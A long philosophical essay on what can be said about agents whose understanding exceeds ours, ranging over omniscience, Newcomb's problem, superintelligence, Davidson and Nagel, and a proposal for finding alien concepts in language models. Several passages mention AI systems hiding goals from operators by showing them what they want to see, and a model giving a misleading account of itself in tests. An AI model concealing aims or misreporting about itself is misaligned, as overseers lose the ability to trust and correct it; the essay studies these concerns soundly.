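# Can we say anything meaningful about an agent whose understanding exceeds ours?

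## In what sense can an agent be beyond us?

Philosophers and theologians have long reasoned about agents that know or understand far more than any human does, and writers on artificial intelligence now do too. Theologians ask what an all-knowing God could foresee. Decision theorists, who study how a rational person should choose, pose puzzles about near-perfect predictors. AI safety researchers ask how a machine much more intelligent than its makers would behave. They all draw conclusions about such agents, usually without having encountered one. Some of these conclusions follow from the author's description of the agent, some hold for any agent, some need evidence, and some do not follow at all. It is hard to tell them apart when "beyond us" can mean several different things, so it helps to begin with the agents that people use in these arguments.

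### The agents

The oldest idea of an agent beyond us is the omniscient God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* entry gives the standard definition, that an agent is omniscient if it knows every true proposition. Such an agent also knows which propositions are false, because for each false proposition, it is true that the proposition is false. Two additions strengthen the definition. An infallible agent could not hold a false belief, whereas a merely omniscient one might just happen never to hold one. An essentially omniscient agent could not have failed to be omniscient. Philosophers dispute whether anything could meet even the plain definition, which may wrongly assume that there is a set of all truths.

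In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), the mathematician and astronomer Laplace imagined a secular counterpart, an intelligence that knows, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of every thing, and can calculate with all of it. Later writers named it Laplace's demon, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Laplace was making a point about probability, which he took to depend partly on our ignorance and which the demon would not need.

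The predictor in Newcomb's problem has a much narrower ability. William Newcomb, a physicist, devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it ten years later. In Nozick's restatement, which Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a Being has an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including yours. In front of you are two boxes. Box 1 holds $1,000, and Box 2 holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only Box 2. The Being has already made its prediction. It put the million in Box 2 if it expected you to take only that box, and left Box 2 empty if it expected you to take both or leave the choice to chance. You know all of this, and the Being knows that you know.

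There are respectable arguments for both choices. The million is already in Box 2 or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. But if the Being keeps predicting as accurately as it has so far, people who take both will almost always find Box 2 empty, while those who take only Box 2 will almost always get the million. Of the first 148 letters from readers of Gardner's column in *Scientific American*, 89 favoured taking only Box 2 and 37 favoured taking both.

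The clash arises even if the Being predicts only slightly better than a coin toss. Let p be the chance that it predicts you correctly, whichever choice you make. Taking only Box 2 is then worth $1,000,000 × p on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 × p + $1,001,000 × (1 − p). Taking only Box 2 comes out ahead once p exceeds 0.5005, at least for someone who values every extra dollar equally. Newcomb himself would have taken only Box 2. Benford, who worked with him and co-wrote *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), recalls that Newcomb saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

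The last agent is a machine. Good (1966), a statistician, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the usual word. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) keeps nearly the same definition. A superintelligence in this sense does not have to be omniscient and could be ignorant of a great deal.

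### Four ways of being beyond us

When people say an agent is beyond us, they most often mean that they cannot predict its choices. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI safety, explains why its moves were unpredictable. Anyone who could say in advance exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But an agent can be unpredictable without being more capable than us. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes an opponent who picks at random among moves that look reasonable to you. You could not predict that opponent's next move, but you would have no particular reason to expect to lose. The moves have no long calculation, strange idea or secret aim behind them.

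An agent's reasoning can also be too long or too fast for us to follow. A satnav compares thousands of routes in about a second, and no driver could check the comparison in that time. Yet a driver who knows the town will often guess the route, and can see the aim (the quickest journey, say) in the settings. Reasoning can be long without being deep. A reader commenting under Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether somebody could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its computations by hand. In principle somebody could, since each step is simple, but there are billions of steps and the person would die before reaching the first move.

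An agent may also use concepts we lack. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of someone in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. Even if the blueprint were short and nobody hid its purpose, the reader might not recognise it as a way to cool a room, because it depends on regularities in the behaviour of gases that nobody had yet worked out. Lacking the concepts is a stronger limitation than failing to think of an option one would recognise at once on seeing it, as chess players do in most games they lose. Someone who lacks an agent's concepts can still predict its behaviour well, just as a dog can learn when its owner will take it for a walk without any concept of office hours. Whether there are concepts that humans could never acquire, a supposed condition that philosophers call cognitive closure, is a separate question. The air conditioner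 is no evidence for it, because later generations learned the physics.

Finally, an agent can hide its goals. A chess hustler loses the first game on purpose to raise the stakes. The stranger he is playing may predict each blunder, and could easily follow the reasoning if someone explained it, but doesn't know the hustler's aim. One concern raised on Arbital is an AI system that models its operators well enough to guess what they want to see and show it to them. That takes some skill at psychology, but no more than con men have. Deep Blue is the reverse case, because its moves were unpredictable but everybody in the room knew its aim.

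An agent can be beyond us in one domain and not in another. Arbital points out that a modern chess program can make moves a novice would never imagine, but the novice still knows that the program will not reach out and knock the board over. In noughts and crosses, no player can be beyond a competent adult, because the adult can play perfectly. Calling an agent "smarter than us" therefore doesn't specify in which domains it exceeds us, or how.

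Sorted this way, the famous agents differ more than they seem to. Laplace's demon calculates with forces and positions, concepts that human astronomers already have, and Laplace thought their work gave a "feeble idea" of what it could do. It also makes no choices for us to predict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Aquinas held that God sees everything together and deduces nothing from anything else. If so, God does no reasoning that could be too long for us to follow. George Mavrodes has conjectured the opposite, that all of God's knowledge is inferential. Newcomb's Being fills the boxes by a published rule, so anyone who knew what you were going to do would know, almost for certain, what it had done. We don't know how it makes its predictions, but the puzzle works for any method.

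Superintelligence is the loosest of the four. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms the book describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do, which is closer to the missing concepts of the air-conditioner case. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It need not be quick, and the guide notes that companies and governments move slowly compared with the people in them. None of these definitions specifies what a superintelligence would want, or whether it would be open about its aims.

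### Stipulated agents and observed ones

A stipulated agent has whatever abilities a thought experiment's author gives it. Omega, a stock character on the discussion site LessWrong, usually plays the predictor in Newcomb's problem. It predicts perfectly in some problems and almost perfectly in others, and it occasionally has enormous powers as well. The LessWrong post *My Fundamental Question About Omega* adds that Omega bears no malice and does not lie. These traits change to suit the puzzle, so it would be odd to ask which account of Omega is accurate.

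Gardner's correspondents tried to outwit the Being, but Nozick could always stipulate that it had foreseen their plans. Some planned to settle on taking only Box 2 while the Being was watching, and then to switch at the last minute. Nozick replied that they gave the predictor too little credit. Another proposed using a device to scan the boxes and then making a choice the Being had not anticipated. Nozick asked what prevented the Being from taking this into account. His clause about people who leave the choice to chance closes a similar loophole in advance. An author can keep adding such stipulations indefinitely without teaching us anything about predictors. The only objection they can't answer is that the description is impossible. Thirteen of the 148 letters held that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four more that the predictor could not exist without a logical contradiction.

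A stipulation can still have unforeseen consequences, and small changes to it can matter a good deal, as Nelson Pike's 1965 argument against free will shows. Suppose that eighty years ago God believed that Jones would mow his lawn tomorrow. Nobody can now undo that past belief. If God cannot be mistaken, the belief guarantees that Jones will mow, and so, Pike argued, Jones is not free to leave the lawn alone. The belief alone would not guarantee this if God were merely omniscient, meaning that God is never wrong but could have been. The argument therefore needs God to be infallible or essentially omniscient, and it also relies on disputed premises about the fixity of the past.

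In Leslie's (1991) version, the chooser has to infer the predictor's skill from evidence, as a scientist would, although the case is still fictional. He has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding as randomly as he could at the last moment. Every time, a note in the second box signed "Professor Laplace" has correctly stated his choice. If the trials were independent and the professor's error rate constant, twenty thousand successes without a failure would put that rate below about 0.015%, with 95% confidence. They would not show whether he foresees the choices or has a hidden mechanism that swaps the notes afterwards. He might also fail tomorrow, or in another room, whereas Nozick's Being can cheat or fail only if Nozick stipulates it.

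Real experiments show the gap between actual predictors and Nozick's even more clearly. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 participants a Newcomb problem with 20 points in one box and possibly 250 in the other, and 65% took only the uncertain box. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) objects that this was not a genuine Newcomb problem. The experimenters claimed their predictor was 92% accurate for people who took one box and 83% accurate for people who took both, when the accuracy should have been the same for each. The participants seem to have believed this claim, but they had no good grounds to. Shafir and Tversky also do not report how they filled the second box. That is a fair complaint about a real predictor, but it would make no sense about Nozick's.

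*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) went further and didn't tell participants how often the predictor was right. Across several studies, its 1,305 participants learned that an AI system had predicted their choice, and that the second box held $3 if the system had predicted they would take only that box. The paper reports that the mere presence of a prediction led people to reason as if the AI already knew what they would do. This is evidence about people, not about the AI. Without a track record, the participants had to assume how capable the predictor was. A thought experiment's author has to specify that, but assuming it outside a thought experiment is a mistake.

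Building an agent is different from stipulating one. Deep Blue's programmers wrote every line of it and chose its aim without knowing which moves it would make. Arguments about superintelligence often begin by stipulating an agent and then make claims about what a built one would do, as Good's does. His machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, and people designed the machine, so it could design a better one. That follows from the definition, but Good's further conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion does not. An explosion requires each improvement to lead to another that is at least as large, or nearly so, and no definition can settle whether real machines would behave that way.

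### Two opposite inferences

An agent can be beyond us without being able to do or know everything. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) observe that writers often assume without argument that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. They dispute this even for a machine with unlimited memory and computing power, provided that the laws of physics still bind it. Much of the assumption's appeal comes from confusing having no limit with having no limit that we can name. People in the tenth century could not have said how far twentieth-century engineers would get, but those engineers still could not build a perpetual-motion machine.

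Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* rejects the other conclusion, that nothing can be said about the agent at all, because Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers that we can know nothing about an agent because we cannot foresee its choices. It is less clear how widely the reply applies. The programmers knew Deep Blue's aim because they had given it that aim and it had no means of concealing another, and we would have neither assurance with an agent that hides its goals.

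## Is it a contradiction to speak of what we cannot comprehend?

Anyone who claims that we can say nothing about an agent whose understanding exceeds ours has already said something about it. Augustine noticed this difficulty around 397, in *On Christian Teaching*. He wrote that if God is unspeakable, we should not even call him unspeakable, because that is already speaking of him. He recommended passing over this clash of words in silence, and he continued to write about God for another thirty years.

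The charge of self-refutation runs as follows. Suppose a thing is incomprehensible, meaning that we can comprehend nothing about it. Then the sentence "it is incomprehensible" is true of it. We understand that sentence, since otherwise we could not justifiably assert it. So we comprehend something about the thing, namely that it is incomprehensible, and this contradicts the supposition.

The argument is valid, and it refutes anyone who means "nothing" literally. Few people do. They usually mean that we cannot understand what the thing is like or why it acts as it does, and there is no contradiction in that. To designate a thing is to pick it out by a description or a label, whereas to grasp it is to have the concepts needed to understand it. A student who lost the thread of a lecture can still refer to "the idea she explained in the last ten minutes". He knows several truths about that idea: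 it took ten minutes, it made the front row laugh, and it will be in the exam. None of them will help him in the exam. That the idea is beyond him is one more truth of the same sort. The physicist David Wolpert answers a similar charge in his essay *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*

This reply implies that we always grasp at least one thing about whatever we designate by a description, because we must understand the description to use it that way. Calling something an agent means saying that it acts, normally for some purpose, and action and purpose are concepts we have. The idea of a wholly incomprehensible agent is therefore contradictory, though there is no contradiction in an agent whose every purpose we fail to understand. A clear description may also fit nothing, as with "the largest prime number", since no such number exists.

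### Saying what God is not

The medieval Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides was stricter than most about what we may say of God. In *The Guide of the Perplexed*, finished around 1190, he argued that no positive description fits God's essence. When we call God powerful, we should mean only that God does not lack power. He also allowed us to describe what God does.

Maimonides thought that denials could still teach us something. He imagined ten people learning what a ship is. The first knows only that ships exist. The others rule out minerals, plants, flat things such as doors, spheres and so on, until the tenth almost has the right idea. But this works, like the game of twenty questions, because everybody already has a rough list of the kinds of thing there are. If the answer is not on any list we could draw up, we can go on denying things forever without getting closer to it. The denials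 may also fit more than one thing. For example, Maimonides held that God has no body, no parts and no place in time, which is also true of the number seven.

If we only say what a thing is not, it is hard to see what we are talking about. In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the character Cleanthes asks how mystics who call God absolutely incomprehensible differ from atheists who say that the first cause of everything is unknown. The philosopher Antony Flew made a similar point in 1950 with a story about two explorers who come upon a clearing in the jungle. One insists that a gardener tends it. Nobody ever sees the gardener, so this explorer concludes that he is invisible. After an electric fence and bloodhounds also fail to detect him, the explorer adds that he is intangible and has no scent. The other explorer asks how this gardener differs from no gardener at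 all.

Maimonides can answer this because his theology is not purely negative. He believed he could prove that the world has a first cause, and that description identifies what all his denials are about. Those who reject the proof still face Flew's question of how a gardener who can't be seen, touched or otherwise detected differs from no gardener at all.

Thomas Aquinas, writing about eighty years later, objected to Maimonides that believers who call God good mean more than that God is not evil. If such words were only denials, he argued, we could just as well call God a body, meaning only that God is not mere potential, like unformed matter. He thought we use these words by analogy. For example, we call both an animal and a medicine healthy. The two meanings differ but are related, because the medicine causes the animal's health. Similarly, he held, we can call God good because the goodness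 of creatures comes from God, who has it in a higher form that we cannot picture.

This explains how a word could be true of something we don't understand, but it explains much less about what the word then means. We can work out how a healthy medicine relates to a healthy animal because we can examine both, but in God's case we can examine only the creatures. The same problem arises when we say that a mind very unlike ours "wants" or "knows" something.

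### Davidson and Nagel on alien concepts

The charge of self-refutation is subtler when what exceeds us is a way of thinking. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we cannot make sense of a set of concepts wholly alien to our own. He held that two groups share a conceptual scheme if somebody can translate one group's language into the other's, so a wholly alien scheme would need a language that we could not translate any significant part of.

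A quick argument against untranslatable languages is that any evidence that we could not interpret some activity as speech would also be evidence that it was not speech. Davidson accepted the conclusion but found the argument unsatisfactory because it comes close to making translatability part of the definition of a language. He was also unconvinced by attempts to reach an alien language in stages. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. We would have only the Saturnian's word, in Saturnian, that he was translating, and we might start to wonder whether our own translations of Saturnian were right.

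In his longer argument, Davidson asks what could make something a language other than the possibility of translating it. One answer is that a language organises the world or our experience. But we can only organise something that has parts, as we tidy the things in a cupboard and not the cupboard itself. A language that organised events like losing a button or stubbing a toe would have to pick out those events, so it would be very like ours. Another answer is that a language, or the theory its speakers hold, fits the evidence. Davidson replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. An alien scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable".

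Here Davidson relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for any language to yield, for each of its sentences, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The second half of the statement translates the German sentence. Davidson inferred that we have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation, and so no understanding of the supposed alien scheme.

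Davidson accepted that translation can fail in places, and thought we can make sense of these failures because so much else translates. But he denied that they show a difference in concepts rather than in opinion. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend calls it a handsome "yawl" (both are two-masted boats). He may have mistaken one for the other. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word differently from you. To interpret him at all, you have to assume that he is right about most things. Davidson concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours. He added that we should not announce that all speakers share one conceptual scheme either, since that claim makes no more sense than its denial.

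The weak step in Davidson's argument is the one from Tarski, whose requirement applies to theories of truth that we write in our own language. If we could not translate Plutonian, we could not write such a theory for it, but Plutonians might still say true things to each other. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) criticizes a different step, arguing that Davidson equivocates when he infers from there being no untranslatable languages that there are no alternative schemes.

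In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel attacked the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of, calling it "crazily self-important". He asked his readers to consider people with a permanent mental age of nine, who will never understand some truths that we do. Likewise, there could be beings who understand truths that we never will. Edward (2009), who reconstructs the exchange in *Nagel on Conceivability*, takes "us" to cover people whose minds are not dramatically better or worse than Nagel's, so pointing out that we might one day upgrade ourselves does not answer the argument.

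The reviewer in The New York Review of Books compared us instead to a dog that cannot understand calculus. Nagel's example answers Davidson better because nine-year-olds, unlike dogs, can argue and have a language that others can translate. One of them could even argue, as Davidson did, that his language can express every truth. If he concluded that he could understand every truth, he would be wrong. We could tell him which truths he had missed, though he would not follow the explanation.

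Edward objects that Nagel only shows why his own view is natural and never addresses Davidson's reason for departing from it, the appeal to Tarski. He also argues that the two views are compatible. Suppose a child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow. Further tests show that the child will only ever follow simple cases. The child isn't missing a concept, since the explanation mentions only kings, moves and so on. So perhaps every truth can be put into our language, as Davidson held, while some of the resulting sentences are beyond our understanding, as Nagel held. The obstacle is then like the satnav's long comparison of routes rather than the physics missing from the eleventh century.

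Nagel's example shows that the idea of truths beyond our comprehension is coherent. It gives little evidence that such truths exist, because we cannot infer our own limits from those of nine-year-olds. Davidson's argument is more convincing about what we could recognise than about what exists. If we could not interpret anything a being did in terms of beliefs or wants, we would have no reason to call it an agent.

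### Proving that something exists without an example

We can't give an example of something that nobody can describe, because giving one would mean describing it. Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz (2011), in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory*, report that Hamkins's eight-year-old son claimed he could describe any number, as long as someone told him the number first.

Mathematicians can often prove that something exists without finding it. Nobody has a million hairs on their head, and London has about nine million people, so at least two Londoners must have the same number of hairs, even if we don't know who they are. A proof by Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, similarly shows that some properties have no description, without identifying any of them.

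In any language with a finite alphabet, each description is a finite string of characters, so we can put all the descriptions in one endless list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. Now suppose there are infinitely many states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and let a property be any way of dividing them into those that have it and those that don't. Suppose also that a list P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on contained every property. Define a property D by the rule that state sₙ has D exactly when it does not have Pₙ. Then D differs from P₁ over s₁, from P₂ over s₂, and so on, so D is not on the list. Therefore no list can contain every property. Since all the descriptions do fit on a list, some properties have no description.

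The last paragraph seems to have described D in English. If the list consists of the properties that English can describe, then D should be on it. Jules Richard published a paradox of this kind in 1905. The usual solution is that the rule for D depends on which property each description picks out, and a precise language cannot express this for all of its own descriptions. We can describe D only in a richer language, which will leave other properties undescribed.

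This restriction causes more trouble than it seems to. Hamkins and colleagues examine a version of the argument about the real numbers, the points on a continuous line. They call it the math-tea argument because one might hear it over tea in a mathematics department. There are uncountably many real numbers but only countably many definitions, so some numbers have no definition. A formula defines a number if it is true of that number alone, so how many numbers we can define depends on what the formulas can use. If they can use only the order of the numbers, we can define none, because order alone doesn't distinguish any point on the line from another. If we add addition and multiplication, we can define only the algebraic numbers, such as the square root of 2. Richer structures let us define more, but as long as we fix the structure in advance, the math-tea argument works and most numbers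 have no definition.

The counting argument can fail when definitions can refer to the whole universe of sets, in which mathematicians can reconstruct nearly all of mathematics. To count the definable numbers there, we have to match each definition with the number it defines, and no formula of set theory does this. Hamkins (2022) explains why in *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end*. Any sentence S is true exactly when the formula "S, and x is the empty set" defines the empty set. A formula that matched definitions with objects would therefore separate the true sentences from the false ones, and Tarski proved that no formula can do that.

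If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, there are models of them (structures in which all the axioms hold) where every object has its own definition, including every real number. Seen from outside, such a model contains only countably many objects, but within the model the real numbers are still uncountable, because the list that would count them is not one of the model's objects. John Myhill published an early version of the result in 1952 and concluded that the familiar argument that some sets have no definition was fallacious.

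The counting argument alone cannot settle whether we can define every real number. Someone who says that some things are beyond all description has to specify which language the descriptions are in and what structure they describe.

### Alien concepts in language models

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) apply the counting argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They ask whether a model might represent and use distinctions that we cannot adequately relate to our own concepts. They call such distinctions "xeno-representations". A model would not have them merely because it was more capable than us or had strange goals. Ideas that we were unlikely to think of but could follow once they were explained would not count either.

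In their counting argument, they assume there are infinitely many possible internal states, so those states have more properties than there are finite descriptions. The objection from set theory mostly doesn't apply to their argument, because they fix a set of states and what each description denotes. It would apply only if the "mathematics" they allow in descriptions meant the whole universe of sets.

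But they concede that real models are finite. A computer stores each activation to a limited precision, so a model has a finite number N of states and 2^N properties, and we could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it. Most properties, however, have no short description. Fewer than 2^(N−10) strings of zeros and ones are shorter than N − 10 digits, so fewer than one property in a thousand has a description that short. If a state consists of 4,096 activations of 16 bits each, N can be as large as 2^65,536, and nobody could write out the description of a typical property.

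But a typical property is a random scatter of states, which is no more use to the model than it is to us. Pierucci and colleagues accept this too, since they count an internal structure as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and takes part in the model's computation. This requirement makes the counting argument irrelevant to their question, though they do not draw that conclusion. A model is a finite program with a finite set of stored numbers, so any distinction it computes has a finite description, however long, in the relevant part of the program. A real model therefore uses no property that lacks a finite description. We might not understand the description, but that is again the difference between designating something and grasping it, which has nothing to do with infinity.

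The proposal is stronger without the counting. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish between identifying a representation experimentally and interpreting what it means. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it, reproduce its pattern of activity and intervene on it with stable effects, and they have interpreted it when they can say in human concepts what it distinguishes. Often they can do both. For example, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in activation space associated with refusing requests. Removing it made models refuse much less, and adding it made them refuse more.

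Most such research starts with a human concept and looks for it inside the model. Researchers train a probe, for instance, on examples that somebody has already labelled. It is then not very surprising that they find so many human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues compare the situation to Fermi's question about why we have seen no aliens, and suspect that the methods are looking in the wrong place. They would begin with the model's internal structure, test what it does, and ask what it means only at the end. A candidate would have to meet three conditions:

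- Researchers can find the same structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
- Intervening on it changes the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to interpret it give weak or unstable answers while the structure itself stays stable.

For the second condition, let Z be the candidate structure's value and Y some measurable outcome. The researchers set Z to a value z, then shift it by an amount δ, and check whether the probabilities of Y change:

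P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Here "do" means that researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. They would compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, since almost any large disturbance will alter what a model writes. They would also look for candidates in one set of data and test them in another, because anyone who searches enough structures and outcomes will find a striking match by chance. The outcome may be odd, such as the first and fifteenth words of a reply both containing the letter "a", as long as researchers can measure it consistently.

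All of this is a plan; the paper reports no experiments, and its examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. In one, an internal feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception to a legal rule and a late branch in a computer program. "Violated expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be grouping them by something more exact for which we have no word. Another example, the "echoid", makes distant pieces of text more likely to share a particular letter or other feature of spelling. The paper admits that humans could describe this regularity completely, so it is hard to see why the paper includes it.

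The third condition is the weakest. If our methods fail to interpret a structure, the methods may be poor, or nobody may have thought of the right idea yet. A reader in the eleventh century would have failed to interpret the blueprint of an air conditioner. The authors grant that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation, and they do not claim that any representation is permanently beyond us. So the programme could find things that we can designate but do not yet grasp, though it could not show that we never will. Davidson need not object to this. He thought a local failure of translation makes sense against a background of much that is shared, and language models share a great deal with us because they learn mostly from human writing.

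Pierucci and colleagues care about this mainly because of safety. Safety testers look for deception, power seeking and other dangers they can already name, and a model might act on a distinction that fits none of these categories. They also discuss tests run by the AI company Anthropic, in which its model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it had reached the real internet. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. Pierucci and colleagues say this is not an example of a xeno-representation, because a model can give a misleading account of itself in entirely human concepts.

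They expect the problem to grow when models train together, because a shared code only has to be useful to the models. They cite Kottur and colleagues, whose artificial agents developed codes that worked almost perfectly and that humans found hard to interpret. But those agents exchanged information about the colours, shapes and styles of objects, so a code can be hard to read even when everything it expresses is familiar.

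## What can be ruled out for any agent, however much it knows?

We can prove some limits on every agent, including those we cannot understand, because the proofs use no facts about how agents think. For example, we know that a superintelligence will never find the largest prime number, because Euclid showed that any finite list of primes leaves one out.

Other proofs assume more than Euclid's does. Some assume that the agent has to announce its answer, or that it is part of the world it describes. Others assume that it calculates step by step, or that its instruments obey quantum mechanics. Each limit applies only to agents that fit the proof's assumptions. For example, a theorem about measurement would not limit a God who needs no instruments.

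### Is there such a thing as every truth?

Omniscience, or knowing every truth, may be logically impossible. In *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth* (1988), Grim examined what the theorems of Cantor and Gödel imply about it. His best-known argument uses Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members. A set of three things has eight subsets, counting the empty set and the whole set. The proof uses the same diagonal argument that showed that some properties have no description. If each member of a set is paired with a subset, the members that don't belong to the subsets they are paired with form a subset that no member is paired with.

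Suppose there is a set T of all truths. For each subset of T, there is a truth about whether that subset contains a given truth, such as that snow is white. These truths are all different, so there are at least as many truths as subsets of T. But T has more subsets than members, so there are more truths than T contains, which contradicts the supposition that it contains them all. Grim concluded that there is no omniscient being, because what such a being knew would be a set of all truths.

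The philosopher Alvin Plantinga wrote to Grim to object, and *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993) contains the exchange that followed. Plantinga was willing to give up the set of all truths, but he asked why knowing every truth should require one. He argued that it makes sense to say that every proposition is either true or not true, even if there is no set of all propositions. Grim answered that logicians explain the word "every" using a set, the domain of things it covers, and that no existing logic explains it for all propositions at once. Plantinga replied that this explanation already uses the word, since it defines "everything is F" as true if every member of the domain is F.

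Grim then restated his argument without sets. Suppose that a property T belongs to all truths and to nothing else, and that each thing with T is paired with a property that at least one of these things has. Let D be the property of having T but lacking the property one is paired with. D cannot be paired with anything that has T, for the same reason as before, so there are more properties of this kind than things with T. But there is a separate truth about each property, for example that it is a property, so there are more truths than things with T.

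Plantinga responded by denying that D exists. Some phrases that seem to describe a property cannot do so. The standard example is "the property of not applying to itself", which would apply to itself if and only if it did not. Grim thought the denial would only postpone the problem, because if D is not a property, it is at least a condition or a specification, and there is a truth about each of those, so the argument can start again. He also wanted a rule for deciding which diagonal constructions to reject, because mathematics depends on many of them. Plantinga had no rule except to give up whichever premise was least plausible.

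Plantinga's best objection is that Grim cannot state his conclusion without contradicting it, because "No proposition is about all propositions" is itself about all propositions. Any argument for this conclusion seems to need a premise about all propositions, and if the conclusion is true, no such premise exists. So the argument cannot be sound. Grim called this "a beautiful and deep piece of work" and gave up the general conclusion. Instead, he would wait for someone to propose a particular omniscient being and then run the argument against that one. Plantinga replied that the premises would still mention all propositions. In the end, Grim preferred to offer no conclusion and claimed only to lead believers in omniscience into "confusion and consternation".

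Lembke (2012) thinks Plantinga decisively won the dispute with Grim. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, answers Grim differently, arguing that being a truth is not a proper "sortal" property, roughly one that marks off separate items we could count, so it does not matter to omniscience that there is no set of all truths.

Grim shows that the usual definition of omniscience is harder to state than it looks. But he and Plantinga agreed that the difficulty isn't specific to God, since it also affects harmless statements like "everything is identical to itself". His argument produces truths of the form "this truth is not in that subset", and an agent ignorant only of truths like these would be as far beyond us as an omniscient one. The argument doesn't affect a superintelligence, which is not assumed to know every truth.

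### How would it know that it knew everything?

Suppose that Plantinga is right and a being could know every truth. The philosopher Bass asks how it could tell that it had missed nothing. He calls the being Todd, to keep God's other attributes out of the discussion, and defines a hider as a being that can conceal its existence perfectly from every other being. If a hider is in hiding, Todd does not know that it is there, so he is not omniscient. If there are no hiders, Todd may correctly believe so, but everything would seem the same to him if one were hiding. He would be right only by luck, and so would not know it. Bass concludes that Todd can know there are no hiders only if he knows that they are impossible.

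It is hard to see how Todd could establish this. The idea of a hider contains no obvious contradiction. A "finder", from whom nothing can hide, would rule hiders out, but Todd would have to rule out hiders before he could be sure that anyone was a finder. Even God couldn't rule them out by reasoning that he created everything and never created a hider. According to traditional theology, God himself is uncreated, so there might be another uncreated being that he has never noticed.

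Perhaps Todd could find a proof that an omniscient being exists, as some theologians claim to have done. He could then infer that there are no hiders, but he still wouldn't know that he was that being. Bass calls this the identification problem. It also arises for other divine attributes. A being who has never failed at anything may be all-powerful, but she may instead never have tried anything difficult enough, or may have had secret help.

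Bass infers that nobody is omniscient, because an omniscient being would know that it was. Others take this self-knowledge for granted. In a proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Martin Fischer suggests that God can form beliefs about what we will do tomorrow much as our friends do. God then "bootstraps" his way to certainty, because he knows that he is omniscient and that his beliefs must therefore be true.

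Bass admits that he has not shown hiders to be possible. They might be impossible even if our logic cannot prove it. He also holds Todd to a stricter standard for knowledge than he applies to the rest of us. He accepts that Susan can know it is raining even if she can't rule out that a film crew is faking the rain. By that standard, Todd could know that there are no hiders if he had good reason to doubt that they exist and was right. Bass replies that nobody could know this unless hiders were impossible, which comes close to assuming what he has to prove.

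It is safer to conclude only that a being who knew everything else might have no way to establish that it did. Similarly, people who have never seen a mouse in their house can't be sure there are none. In a footnote, Bass imagines things that Martians can detect but humans cannot, others that Jupiterians can detect but Martians cannot, and so on. If this series has no end, there is no greatest possible knowledge, just as there is no largest whole number. Grim had raised the same possibility when Plantinga suggested defining omniscience as the greatest possible knowledge, and Plantinga accepted that it might be so.

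### Telling a contrarian what he will do

A more practical limit concerns forecasts that people hear. Suppose a predictor has to tell you whether you will have soup or salad for lunch, and you have decided to have whichever one it does not name. Its forecast will then be wrong, however much it knows.

Even an omniscient predictor cannot correctly announce what a contrarian will do, because the contrarian does the opposite of whatever is announced. The contrarian needs no intelligence to do this. It could be a lamp that lights up when the predictor announces "off" and stays dark when the predictor announces "on".

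The argument excludes only a correct forecast delivered to someone who is able and determined to falsify it. The predictor may still know that you will have salad once it has said soup, and it can tell the waiter so or put the forecast in a sealed envelope. Newcomb's predictor avoids the problem by not telling the chooser what it has foreseen. If Box 2 were made of glass, you could resolve to take both boxes if you saw the million and only Box 2 if you saw that it was empty, and the predictor would be wrong either way. Nozick could not have fixed this with another stipulation, because the description of the case would contradict itself.

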